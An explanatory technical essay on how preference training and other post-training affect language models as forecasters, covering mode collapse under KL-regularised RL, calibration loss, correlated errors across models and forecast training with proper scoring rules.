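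If the raters reward "40%" with 1 and the other two forecasts with 0, and β is 0.5, the weight of "40%" is multiplied by exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or 7.39. That gives it 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96, while the others stay at 0.3 each. Dividing by the total of 3.56 gives "40%" a probability of 83%. The table also shows the results of a weaker penalty and of raters favouring a different forecast.

| Rewarded forecast | β | Share saying "20%" | Share saying "40%" | Share saying "60%" | Mean of many runs | Diversity term |
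|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 0.024 |
| "40%" | 0.5 | 8% | 83% | 8% | 40% | 0.007 |
| "40%" | 0.1 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | 40% | under 0.001 |
| "20%" | 0.5 | 76% | 14% | 10% | 27% | 0.017 |

Rewarding "40%" does not change the mean forecast, so an ensemble of many runs stays as accurate as before. Rewarding "20%" lowers the mean from 40% to 27%, and if 40% of such events happen, the expected Brier score of the average worsens from 0.24 to 0.257 (lower is better). The view that alignment lowers a model's value therefore holds only if raters favour forecasts for reasons other than accuracy, which they may well do when they don't know the outcomes.

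The penalty is often weak in practice. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. If the starting model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the better-rewarded answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They conclude that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set, so better optimisation would not prevent it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to the reward term, and treats the penalty as a restraint that needs careful tuning.

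However, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the optimum never reduces an answer's probability to zero if the starting model gave it some. The proof is sound but of little practical use to a forecaster, because with β at 0.1 in the example, a run would give an answer other than "40%" only about once in 15,000 tries. GX-Chen and colleagues themselves show a more serious limit on the mechanism, which is that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities at any β. If raters were indifferent between the three forecasts, preference training would not change the forecasts' proportions.

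### Why raters might favour the usual forecast

Raters are seldom indifferent, and even a modest majority can have a large effect. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the difference in reward is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85. A model that gives A and B equally often before training with β = 0.5 will give A 84% of the time afterward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this kind of amplification can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and that in extreme cases the minority's answer disappears.

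What the majority prefers may be whatever is most familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, draw on psychological findings that people like things they have met before and find easily processed text more truthful. They call the resulting preference typicality bias and write the reward as

r(y) = true usefulness + α × ln π_ref(y) + noise

The base model's probability for a text is used to measure how typical the text is, and α measures how much raters care about typicality. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so correctness could not explain a difference in their helpfulness ratings. Raters favoured the more typical answer, with α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

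With this reward, the formula for the optimum raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α ÷ β, so the relative probabilities of equally useful answers depend only on how typical they are. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, the power is 2.14, which raises the probability of the answer "40%" in the example above only from 40% to 48%. If the base model instead gave "40%" a probability of 60% and the others 20% each, the 60% would rise to 84%. These figures are illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token and the formula applies to whole answers.

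This bias seems likely to affect forecasting. A rater who cannot look up the outcome has little basis for choosing between well-argued forecasts of 20% and 40%, so the one with the more familiar story has the advantage. However, Zhang and colleagues' experiments covered tasks such as jokes, stories and simulated dialogues, and did not test whether raters prefer typical forecasts. Raters may respond to the prose around a probability and hardly notice the number.

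Other preferences could push the forecast probability itself towards 50% or away from it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists "excessively hedging" among the possible side effects of RLHF. A mechanism that makes a model's answers more alike can therefore still produce forecasts near 50%, because the answers may concentrate on a cautious probability as well as on an extreme one.

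### How companies' models could move together

Suppose a second company's base model answers "20%" with probability 0.6, "40%" with probability 0.3 and "60%" with probability 0.1. The mean of its runs is 30%, ten points below the other company's 40%. If both companies' raters reward "40%" and β is 0.5, the second model's mean rises to 37% and most of the disagreement disappears. If the second company's raters reward "20%" instead, its mean falls to 22% and the two models move further apart. Alignment makes models from different companies more alike only if the companies reward similar things.

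Small overlaps in training data might be enough to give models similar preferences. In an experiment in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model preferred answers with lists 51% of the time. Adding list-heavy examples amounting to 0.7% of the training data raised this to 77.5%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found strong preferences in reward models and in language models that act as judges, including an 89.5% preference for structured answers, and traced such preferences to the training data of widely used reward models. Companies that use the same public datasets, or use one another's models as judges, could pass these preferences on to their own models. But both papers concern the style of answers, and a shared preference for lists does not necessarily make models' forecasts more similar.

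*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which is closer to forecasting, examines how models behave when they should choose at random. Models from different companies favoured "Maybe" when offered "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", and most also favoured option C because of its label alone. Shared biases like these could produce shared errors. However, the biases could equally come from the similar text used to pretrain all the models, rather than from alignment, and only a comparison with base models could rule that out.

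The convergence is also incomplete. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a 2026 paper, reviews work showing that panels of models converge on open-ended questions, but it also describes each model as having its own fingerprint, such as Gemma's frequent use of the name Elara for characters. Some of the similarity among forecasting bots arises simply because their makers use closely related models. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which cover early 2026, the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts.

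### The early calibration evidence

The view began with a result in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave the tokens A, B, C and D. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. On a separate set of exams, the average score hardly changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. Post-training had preserved the model's knowledge but made its token probabilities a less reliable measure of that knowledge.

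An average calibration gap of 0.074 adds at least 0.074² = 0.0055 to a Brier score. Averaging ten runs improved the AIA Forecaster's score by slightly less, 0.0042, so the gap is large enough to matter to an ensemble if it carries over to forecasts and nobody corrects it. OpenAI did not publish separate calibration results for each stage of post-training, so it is unclear which stage caused the gap.

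Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested each alignment stage in turn on LLaMA-7B, a small base model from Meta. They measured calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers generally worsened calibration. Alpaca, a dataset that a GPT-3 model expanded from 175 seed tasks, worsened it more than an equal number of conversations written by volunteers. After one pass through the volunteers' data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, though further passes reversed this. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model did not significantly worsen calibration further.

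Most of the harm came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same log loss as pretraining, and this is evidence against blaming the reward formula. Log loss teaches a model the frequencies of its training text, and Alpaca's text was narrow and repetitive. But the finding that RLHF is nearly harmless is weaker than it looks. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their own tests showed that LoRA protects calibration during supervised fine-tuning. The RLHF stage also began from a model whose calibration had already worsened, and GPT-4 ranked the answers in place of human raters.

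### What later comparisons changed

The loss is larger in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU. The tuned version was more accurate in every pair, but the average calibration error rose from 0.062 to 0.220. The extreme case was the smallest Gemma model, which after tuning answered 58% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.42, so it must have assigned nearly 100% probability to almost every answer it chose. Most of the average increase remained when the researchers prompted the tuned models like base models, without the chat format, so the format is only a minor cause.

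Researchers have also attributed poor calibration to different training stages. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning then restored good calibration, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues' findings suggest. The training examples probably explain the difference. They covered benchmark tasks and the model's evaluations of its own answers, and for some tasks the researchers kept only reasoning that had led to a correct answer, whereas Alpaca's examples taught a model how to sound like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not always harm calibration, and part of the damage in recent models may come from reinforcement learning on checkable results, which is not alignment in the sense used here.

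The damage does not look inevitable either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes it to developers optimising what they measure and seldom measuring calibration. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues found poor calibration across several models and alignment methods, and proposed further fine-tuning with a calibration term in the objective.

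### Exam questions and future events

All of these calibration results come from questions whose answers already existed, and many of those answers were probably in the training text. When dynomight found Lin's claim intuitive, a commenter, Sune, replied with a deeper objection. If a base model continued a story many times, the share of continuations in which an event happens might well be calibrated, provided that the stories in its training data were representative. A percentage that the model writes may not be, because pretraining teaches it how often people write "70%" in such a place, not how often such events occur. If the writers were overconfident, a base model that imitated them perfectly would be overconfident too.

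Further tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues support this. When they asked models to state a percentage for each possible answer, the base versions had an average calibration error of 0.39 and the tuned versions, in chat format, 0.61. The base models were still better calibrated, but an error of 0.39 is far from perfect. The case for base models is therefore strongest when a forecaster reads their token probabilities, and much weaker when the models have to write a number, as they do in most forecasting bots.

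Some evidence suggests that calibration on exams and calibration on forecasts are connected. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to forecast, using questions generated from daily news, then tested them on events from May to August 2025. The models' forecasts became better calibrated, and so did their answers on popular benchmarks. This makes it more plausible that a model which loses calibration on exams also loses it on forecasts. But the study showed an improvement carrying over from forecasts to exams, in models that were already post-trained, while the argument against alignment depends on damage carrying over from exams to forecasts.

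## The view that models would err together without alignment

Language models may share errors for reasons that have little to do with alignment. Developers pretrain them on much of the same public text, build nearly all of them as transformers, and often give them the same news before they forecast. If these causes explain most of the shared error, base models would make the same mistakes, and an ensemble would gain little by using them.

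Pretraining alone could produce shared errors. A base model learns the frequencies of its training text, so two companies that train on the same text are aiming at the same probabilities. If most articles about ceasefire talks overstate the chance of a deal, both models learn to overstate it, and better pretraining only makes their forecasts more alike. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 12,000 answers about writing systems from four models made by competing companies. The models differed in accuracy but tended to err in the same directions, which the paper attributes to their common training text.

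### How often two wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared error on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used published answers from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by HuggingFace, a site that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Excluding correct answers keeps two accurate models from looking alike merely because both are usually right. They also used a regression to estimate how agreement varies with the models' company, architecture and accuracy.

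| | HELM | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random | 33% | 12.7% |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Added if both come from the same company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Added if both have the same architecture | not tested | 7.6 points |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.6 points | 5.0 points |

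On HELM, accuracy matters far more than which company made the models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found that models used as judges were about as correlated across companies as within them. On HuggingFace, shared architecture matters most, but "architecture" is a software label there, such as Llama or Qwen2. Many models with the same label are fine-tuned from the same few base models, so the 7.6 points probably reflect shared pretraining as well as shared design.

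Models from different companies can also share an origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A common origin seems more likely than coincidence, and an ensemble containing both models would in effect have one fewer member than it appears to.

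In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues subtracted a human's rating from each model's. The resulting errors had an average correlation of about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret because any oddity in the human's rating moves every model's error in the same direction, as a shared outcome does in forecasting.

### Why stronger models agree more when they are wrong

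When two models are both wrong, stronger models could agree more often than weaker ones even if they had learned from entirely different texts. A weak model that cannot rule out any of three wrong options picks among them at random, so two such models agree on a third of the questions they both get wrong. A stronger model may rule out two of those options and err only by choosing the third, in which case two such models agree on every question they both get wrong.

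Faulty questions add to the effect. Suppose that 2 questions in 100 have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that good models give the true answer to both. These questions account for 2 of the 30 errors recorded for a model that scores 70%, but 2 of the 5 recorded for a model that scores 95%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question to which every model tested answered D although the answer key listed B, so either the models share a misconception or the key is wrong.

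More accurate models can agree more often when both are wrong and still give the same wrong answer to fewer questions overall. If two models each miss 40% of the questions, share half of those misses, and agree on half of the shared misses, they give the same wrong answer to 10% of all questions. If two better models each miss 10%, share half of those misses, and agree on 80% of the shared misses, they give the same wrong answer to 4%. The finding about accuracy also depends on the measure. When Kim and colleagues counted agreement on all questions that at least one of the two models missed, accuracy by itself had almost no effect on agreement in the HuggingFace data. Models of similar accuracy still tended to agree, whether both were strong or both were weak.

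Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of the probability a model gives each option:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

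Architecture seems to affect similarity less than training does. Goel and colleagues compared two base models from the Falcon3 family, one a transformer and the other built on Mamba, a different architecture. Their similarity was 0.062. The Falcon3 transformer was less similar to two transformers from other companies (0.042 and 0.024), so sharing a family mattered more than sharing an architecture. The Mamba model was even less similar to those two transformers (0.017 and 0.011), so architecture may also have some effect. The comparison covers only a few models, and all the values are small on a scale where zero means no more agreement than expected.

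### Tempting wrong answers

Random choice among the wrong options is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of the models that miss a question, and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two of these models choosing independently would agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the average on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

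Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this objection on data from the same two leaderboards. They fitted a model from educational testing in which the chance of handling an answer option correctly depends on the language model's ability and the option's difficulty:

chance = Φ(a × ability + d)

Φ turns any number into a probability, d is how easy the option is to judge, and a is how strongly ability matters. A tempting wrong option counts as difficult. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

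A question's difficulty has to be estimated from the answers of the same models whose errors are being compared. If every model in the sample has picked up the same false belief, the calculation attributes the error to a difficult option instead of a shared fault. When Jo and colleagues fitted their equation to OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed hardly correlated, but correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. For HELM, they could not tell whether difficulty or shared error explained the agreement. On HuggingFace, the models formed two clusters that matched their origins better than their accuracy or best subjects, and they concluded that some of the shared error there is real. Goel and colleagues, who measured difficulty by how many models missed a question,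 found similarity nearly constant across easy and hard questions.

Comparing models with people is another check, because if models agree on a wrong option that is tempting in itself, people should tend to choose it too. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared the wrong choices of language models and people on 502 reading questions. People's most popular wrong option was also the models' top wrong choice on 53.9% of the questions, compared with 34.9% expected by chance. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that models resembled one another closely and human test-takers very little. Plausibility to people therefore explains only part of the agreement among models. Even that part might come from pretraining, because the training text contains people's misconceptions.

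Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how much space a program could save by compressing their texts together. For each pair, they estimated how tempting the wrong options were from the answers of all the other models. Pairs with the most similar writing had an excess agreement in error of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for pairs with the least similar writing, where zero is the level expected by chance. Both figures may be too high, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate and so makes little allowance for questions that are hard for all models. That problem affects similar and dissimilar pairs alike, so the gap between them is better evidence than either figure that some errors are shared for reasons other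 than the question.

The format of multiple-choice exams also makes models' errors similar. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. This preference has no obvious counterpart in a forecast stated as a percentage.

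### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Shared errors can limit the accuracy of a group of models, as a recent legal exam shows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The models clustered more by ability than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

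Manrique and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that majority voting does not help. The 15 models' average accuracy was 74.6%, and the majority vote was almost ten points more accurate than that, beating 11 of the 15. It still fell well short of the 98% or so that 15 models of that accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this does not support their inference that the group collectively knew the answers. If 15 people guessed independently, each with a 25% chance of being right, the chance that at least one would be right is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%.

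The 87% is hard to compare with the 60% on HELM. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

Some of the hardest questions were hard for reasons that no change in training would remove. Several were about a document that the prompt did not include, and one was about a 2024 court ruling that the researchers judged too recent for the models' training data. Another had an option with the contradictory figure "thirty percent (10%)". Base models would probably have failed these questions too.

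### Reading the same news

Two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must have given the same answer, so the measure used on HELM would always be 100% for such questions. The relevant comparison for forecasts is whether the models miss on the same questions and by how much. In forecasting, the evidence the models read is a separate source of shared error.

Suppose one model gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 40%. Both then read an article reporting something they think is six times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The first model's odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and its probability to 60%. The second's odds rise from 0.67 to 4, and its probability to 80%. If the article was misleading and the event does not happen, their squared errors rise from 0.04 and 0.16 to 0.36 and 0.64. This calculation requires only that both models take the article as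 evidence in the same direction, whether or not either has been aligned.

The article adds the same amount, ln 6 = 1.79, to both forecasts in log-odds. This leaves the distance between them unchanged and gives both the same error, which averaging cannot remove. The article may still be worth reading, because good information makes every model more accurate even as it makes their remaining errors more alike.

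Whoever builds the ensemble can largely control this cause, unlike pretraining. Tao and colleagues gave all their models the same search results. Letting each model do its own research should reduce the overlap, though separate searches may well lead to the same news agency's report.

### Too few base models to tell

None of the large comparisons was designed to separate the effects of alignment from those of pretraining. Judging by their names, about 20 of HELM's 71 models were base models, but the regression has no term for alignment. All the HELM models that scored 80% or more were aligned, so the apparent effect of accuracy may partly be an effect of alignment. On HuggingFace, only about ten of the 349 models were base models from major developers, and most of the others were fine-tuned versions of a few families. The 15 models in the Colombian test were all aligned. Tieman and Markou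 note that the differences they measured in models' writing could come from post-training or prompting as well as from the underlying model.

The same uncertainty applies to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured error correlations between chat models from three companies. It lists overlapping training data, similar architecture and convergence through RLHF as possible causes of the correlations, but does not test them against one another.

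The Falcon3 comparison found a little similarity among base models, which gives some support to the view that pretraining is the main cause. But Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. Shared pretraining alone does not explain this difference, and they suggest that developers may have fine-tuned their models on similar sets of instructions.

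## The view that post-training makes models better ensemble members

The case for post-training is that an ensemble member must first be accurate. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, in which the forecasting company Mantic describes its methods, lists both accuracy and low correlation with the other members as conditions.

The Bates–Granger condition shows how much accuracy matters. A member with a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better) should get a positive weight alongside an ensemble that scores 0.15 only if the correlation between their errors is below √(0.15 ÷ 0.25) = 0.77. That may be hard to achieve on yes-or-no questions, because the shared outcome pushes every correlation up. If training improves the member's score to 0.19, the limit rises to 0.89.

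### The abilities a forecaster needs

A forecasting bot has to follow the question's terms, find recent news, reason about it and state a probability. Pretraining supplies much of the necessary knowledge, and post-training teaches the model to do these tasks.

Chandak and colleagues found that giving models five relevant passages from news articles improved their forecasting accuracy by 9–18% across several model families and sizes. A base model could read the same passages, but it would probably need another program to find them.

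The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models to judge biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug raises the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell, from the results of related experiments. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better when it reasoned before answering, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers trained it with a proper scoring rule. The version with the best Brier score, 0.177, had been modified to output a single number instead of text. Researchers could in principle modify a base model the same way, so a model may not need alignment to give a usable probability.

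Alignment does not guarantee that a model will submit a forecast. In Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), *Do Your Own Research*, an aligned model with search tools submitted forecasts on only 79% of questions before forecast training and on nearly all afterward. A missing forecast does less harm in an ensemble than in a test of one model, because the other members still answer.

### How forecast training works

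Training a model to forecast requires questions whose outcomes the researchers know but the model does not. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used news published up to a cutoff date to generate yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A separate language model read later news and decided each outcome without seeing any forecasts. The researchers discarded the questions it could not settle with confidence, which left 5,120 for training.

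The model being trained reads a question and the earlier news, reasons, and states a probability. It does this four times for each question. Each forecast then gets a reward from a proper scoring rule, which is the log score in *Future-as-Label* and the Brier score in most similar studies. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each run with the others on the same question:

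advantage = reward for this run − average reward for all runs on the question

Suppose the four runs give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the event happens, and the reward is minus the squared error. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30, so the advantages are −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning and forecasts of the last two runs more likely, and those of the first two less likely. A poor forecast can earn a high reward by luck on any one question, but luck tends to average out over thousands of questions. Because the scoring rule is proper, the expected reward is highest when the model states the probability that the evidence supports.

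The standard version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that this encourages overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and two runs forecast 0% and 10%. Nine times out of ten the event does not happen, and the 0% forecast scores better by 0.01. The tenth time it scores worse by 0.19. On average the 10% forecast scores better by 0.01, as it should. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the better forecast an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the margin. Because the 0% forecast scores better nine times out of ten, training pushes the model toward certainty.

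In their experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained with the division were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, although some of that model's answers switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text.

### What the training improved

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 Polymarket questions with news headlines, then on a larger set that added about 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215 and a calibration error of 0.089. Combining seven runs of the trained model lowered these to 0.190 and 0.062. OpenAI's o1, which is probably far larger, had a Brier score of 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. Combining runs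 explains only part of the improvement, since a version trained on just the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199 without combining runs.

*Future-as-Label* more clearly separates the effect of training from the effect of combining runs. On 293 Metaculus questions, a single run of Qwen3-32B scored 0.247 before training and 0.179 after (lower is better). Taking the median of seven runs of the untrained model improved its score only to 0.239. On 500 generated questions, the median of seven untrained runs was slightly worse than one run (0.248 against 0.243), while training improved the score to 0.198.

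Much of the gain on the Metaculus questions came from better calibration, with calibration error falling from 0.2175 to 0.1042. Shifting the original model's forecasts in each bin to match the outcomes would have improved its Brier score by at least 0.2175² = 0.047, to 0.200 or better. That 0.047 is about 70% of the improvement from training. This correction uses hindsight, so a real one would do less well, but someone building an ensemble could get some of the benefit without training the model. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which a separate calibration program outperformed fine-tuning for forecasting.

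Igoe and colleagues measured calibration separately from the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Given a true and a false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 assigned the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. But their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, largely because their probabilities were too low on average. The best of the trained Qwen3 versions ranked 82% of such pairs correctly. When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, the improvement in calibration carried over, but the improvement in ranking, which matters more to an ensemble, did not. Experiments had already tested these hypotheses, so the results may not apply to forecasts of world events.

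Chandak and colleagues trained models on open-ended questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister. For each of 52,183 questions made from news articles, the model had to name an answer and state the probability that it was right. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model states q, their version of the Brier reward averages

2cq − q²

The average reward is highest when q = c, where it equals c². An answer with a 10% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. Trained on this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. With one point added for each correct answer, the 10% answer earns 0.11 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on q, so the model still does best by stating the true chance.

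The quality of the questions mattered as much as the reward. More than 40% of the questions selected from the articles originally contained their own answers. *Curating the Future* (2026), the conference version of the same work, reports that training on the uncurated questions worsened performance.

### Training a model to search

In these experiments the researchers collected the news before training began. Afifi and colleagues instead let Qwen3.5-35B-A3B search the web up to three times per question during training, with filters to remove anything published after the cutoff date. They trained it on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, using the Brier score as the reward and hiding the market price. *FutureWorld* (2026) also trains a model to choose its searches, but it uses live questions and updates the model each day as outcomes arrive.

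Afifi and colleagues' trained model scored 0.254 on 265 later questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools and cost about twenty times as much to run. Training reduced calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and attempted searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per run.

The paper presents this as beating the frontier models, but a gap of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be chance. Both models also did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, while the market price scored 0.189. The test was hard because the researchers kept only questions that the market put between 10% and 90%. The trained model's forecasts still contain some information, because correcting its calibration error in hindsight would bring its score to 0.238 or better. The result is evidence that training made a small model about as good as a larger one on these questions, but it doesn't show that either would improve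 a strong ensemble.

One small live test had mixed results. *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bot that entered a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 using a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained to forecast. This bot scored worse than a simpler bot on yes-or-no questions (−0.7 against 2.4, where higher is better) but better on numerical ones (14.6 against 9.3).

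### Starting from an aligned model

All these experiments measure what forecast training adds to a model that has already been through other post-training. The papers' vocabulary can hide this.

| Study | Starting model | The study's term for it |
|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | "base model" |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | "pretrained baseline" |
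| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking version | "initial policy" |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | "untrained base" |
| Igoe and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | "starting checkpoint" |

The developer of the first of these models made it by supervised fine-tuning of a true base model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 800,000 examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues could have made the missing comparison by giving that base model the same forecast training, but they report no such test.

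Without it, the improvements fit two opposite accounts of alignment. Alignment may have prepared the models for forecast training by teaching them to follow instructions, or it may have worsened their calibration, which forecast training may then have corrected. In either case, the results support forecast training but don't show whether preference training was worthwhile.

An earlier experiment helps to separate the method of preference training from its aim. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used DPO, a common alignment method, to train two 14-billion-parameter models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the same DeepSeek model, to forecast more accurately. Each model forecast each question twice, and the forecast closer to the real outcome became the preferred one. On 2,300 later questions, Phi-4's Brier score improved from 0.221 to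 0.200 and the DeepSeek model's from 0.212 to 0.197. Control versions trained on randomly chosen preferences scored 0.214 and 0.212 respectively, so most of the improvement came from training on the outcomes. The paper calls both starting models "base", although both had already been through post-training.

Preference optimisation can therefore improve forecasts when the preferences reflect accuracy, though human raters' preferences may not. Even when the preferences are based on outcomes, DPO uses only which forecast was closer, not by how much, so it should favour extreme forecasts for the same reason that GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. Consistent with this, the share of Phi-4's forecasts with a squared error above 0.5 rose from 7.3% to 8.9%, while the share below 0.05 rose from 21% to 36%. The more extreme forecasts were right often enough to reduce the average error.

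### Training many models on the same questions

Forecast training could also make models more alike. Models trained on the same questions with the same proper scoring rule all get their best expected score by forecasting the true probability given the evidence. If they all learned to give that forecast, the ensemble would lose diversity but gain accuracy. The risk is that they also learn the peculiarities of the training questions.

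In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions, 27% of which resolved Yes, using a different proper scoring rule as the reward for each version. They compared these with the released model, which they call "base". All five versions gave low probabilities more often than the released model did. This helped on the test questions, 28.5% of which resolved Yes, but it would give all five versions a shared error on questions where Yes is more common.

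The five versions had Brier scores of 0.165 to 0.173 after training, compared with 0.186 before, and calibration errors of 0.043 to 0.095, compared with 0.110. A statistical breakdown of the scores suggested that versions with similar accuracy had different mixtures of bias, information and noise. An ensemble might therefore benefit from members trained with different rewards. The researchers did not test such an ensemble, and their main comparison used one training run per reward, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

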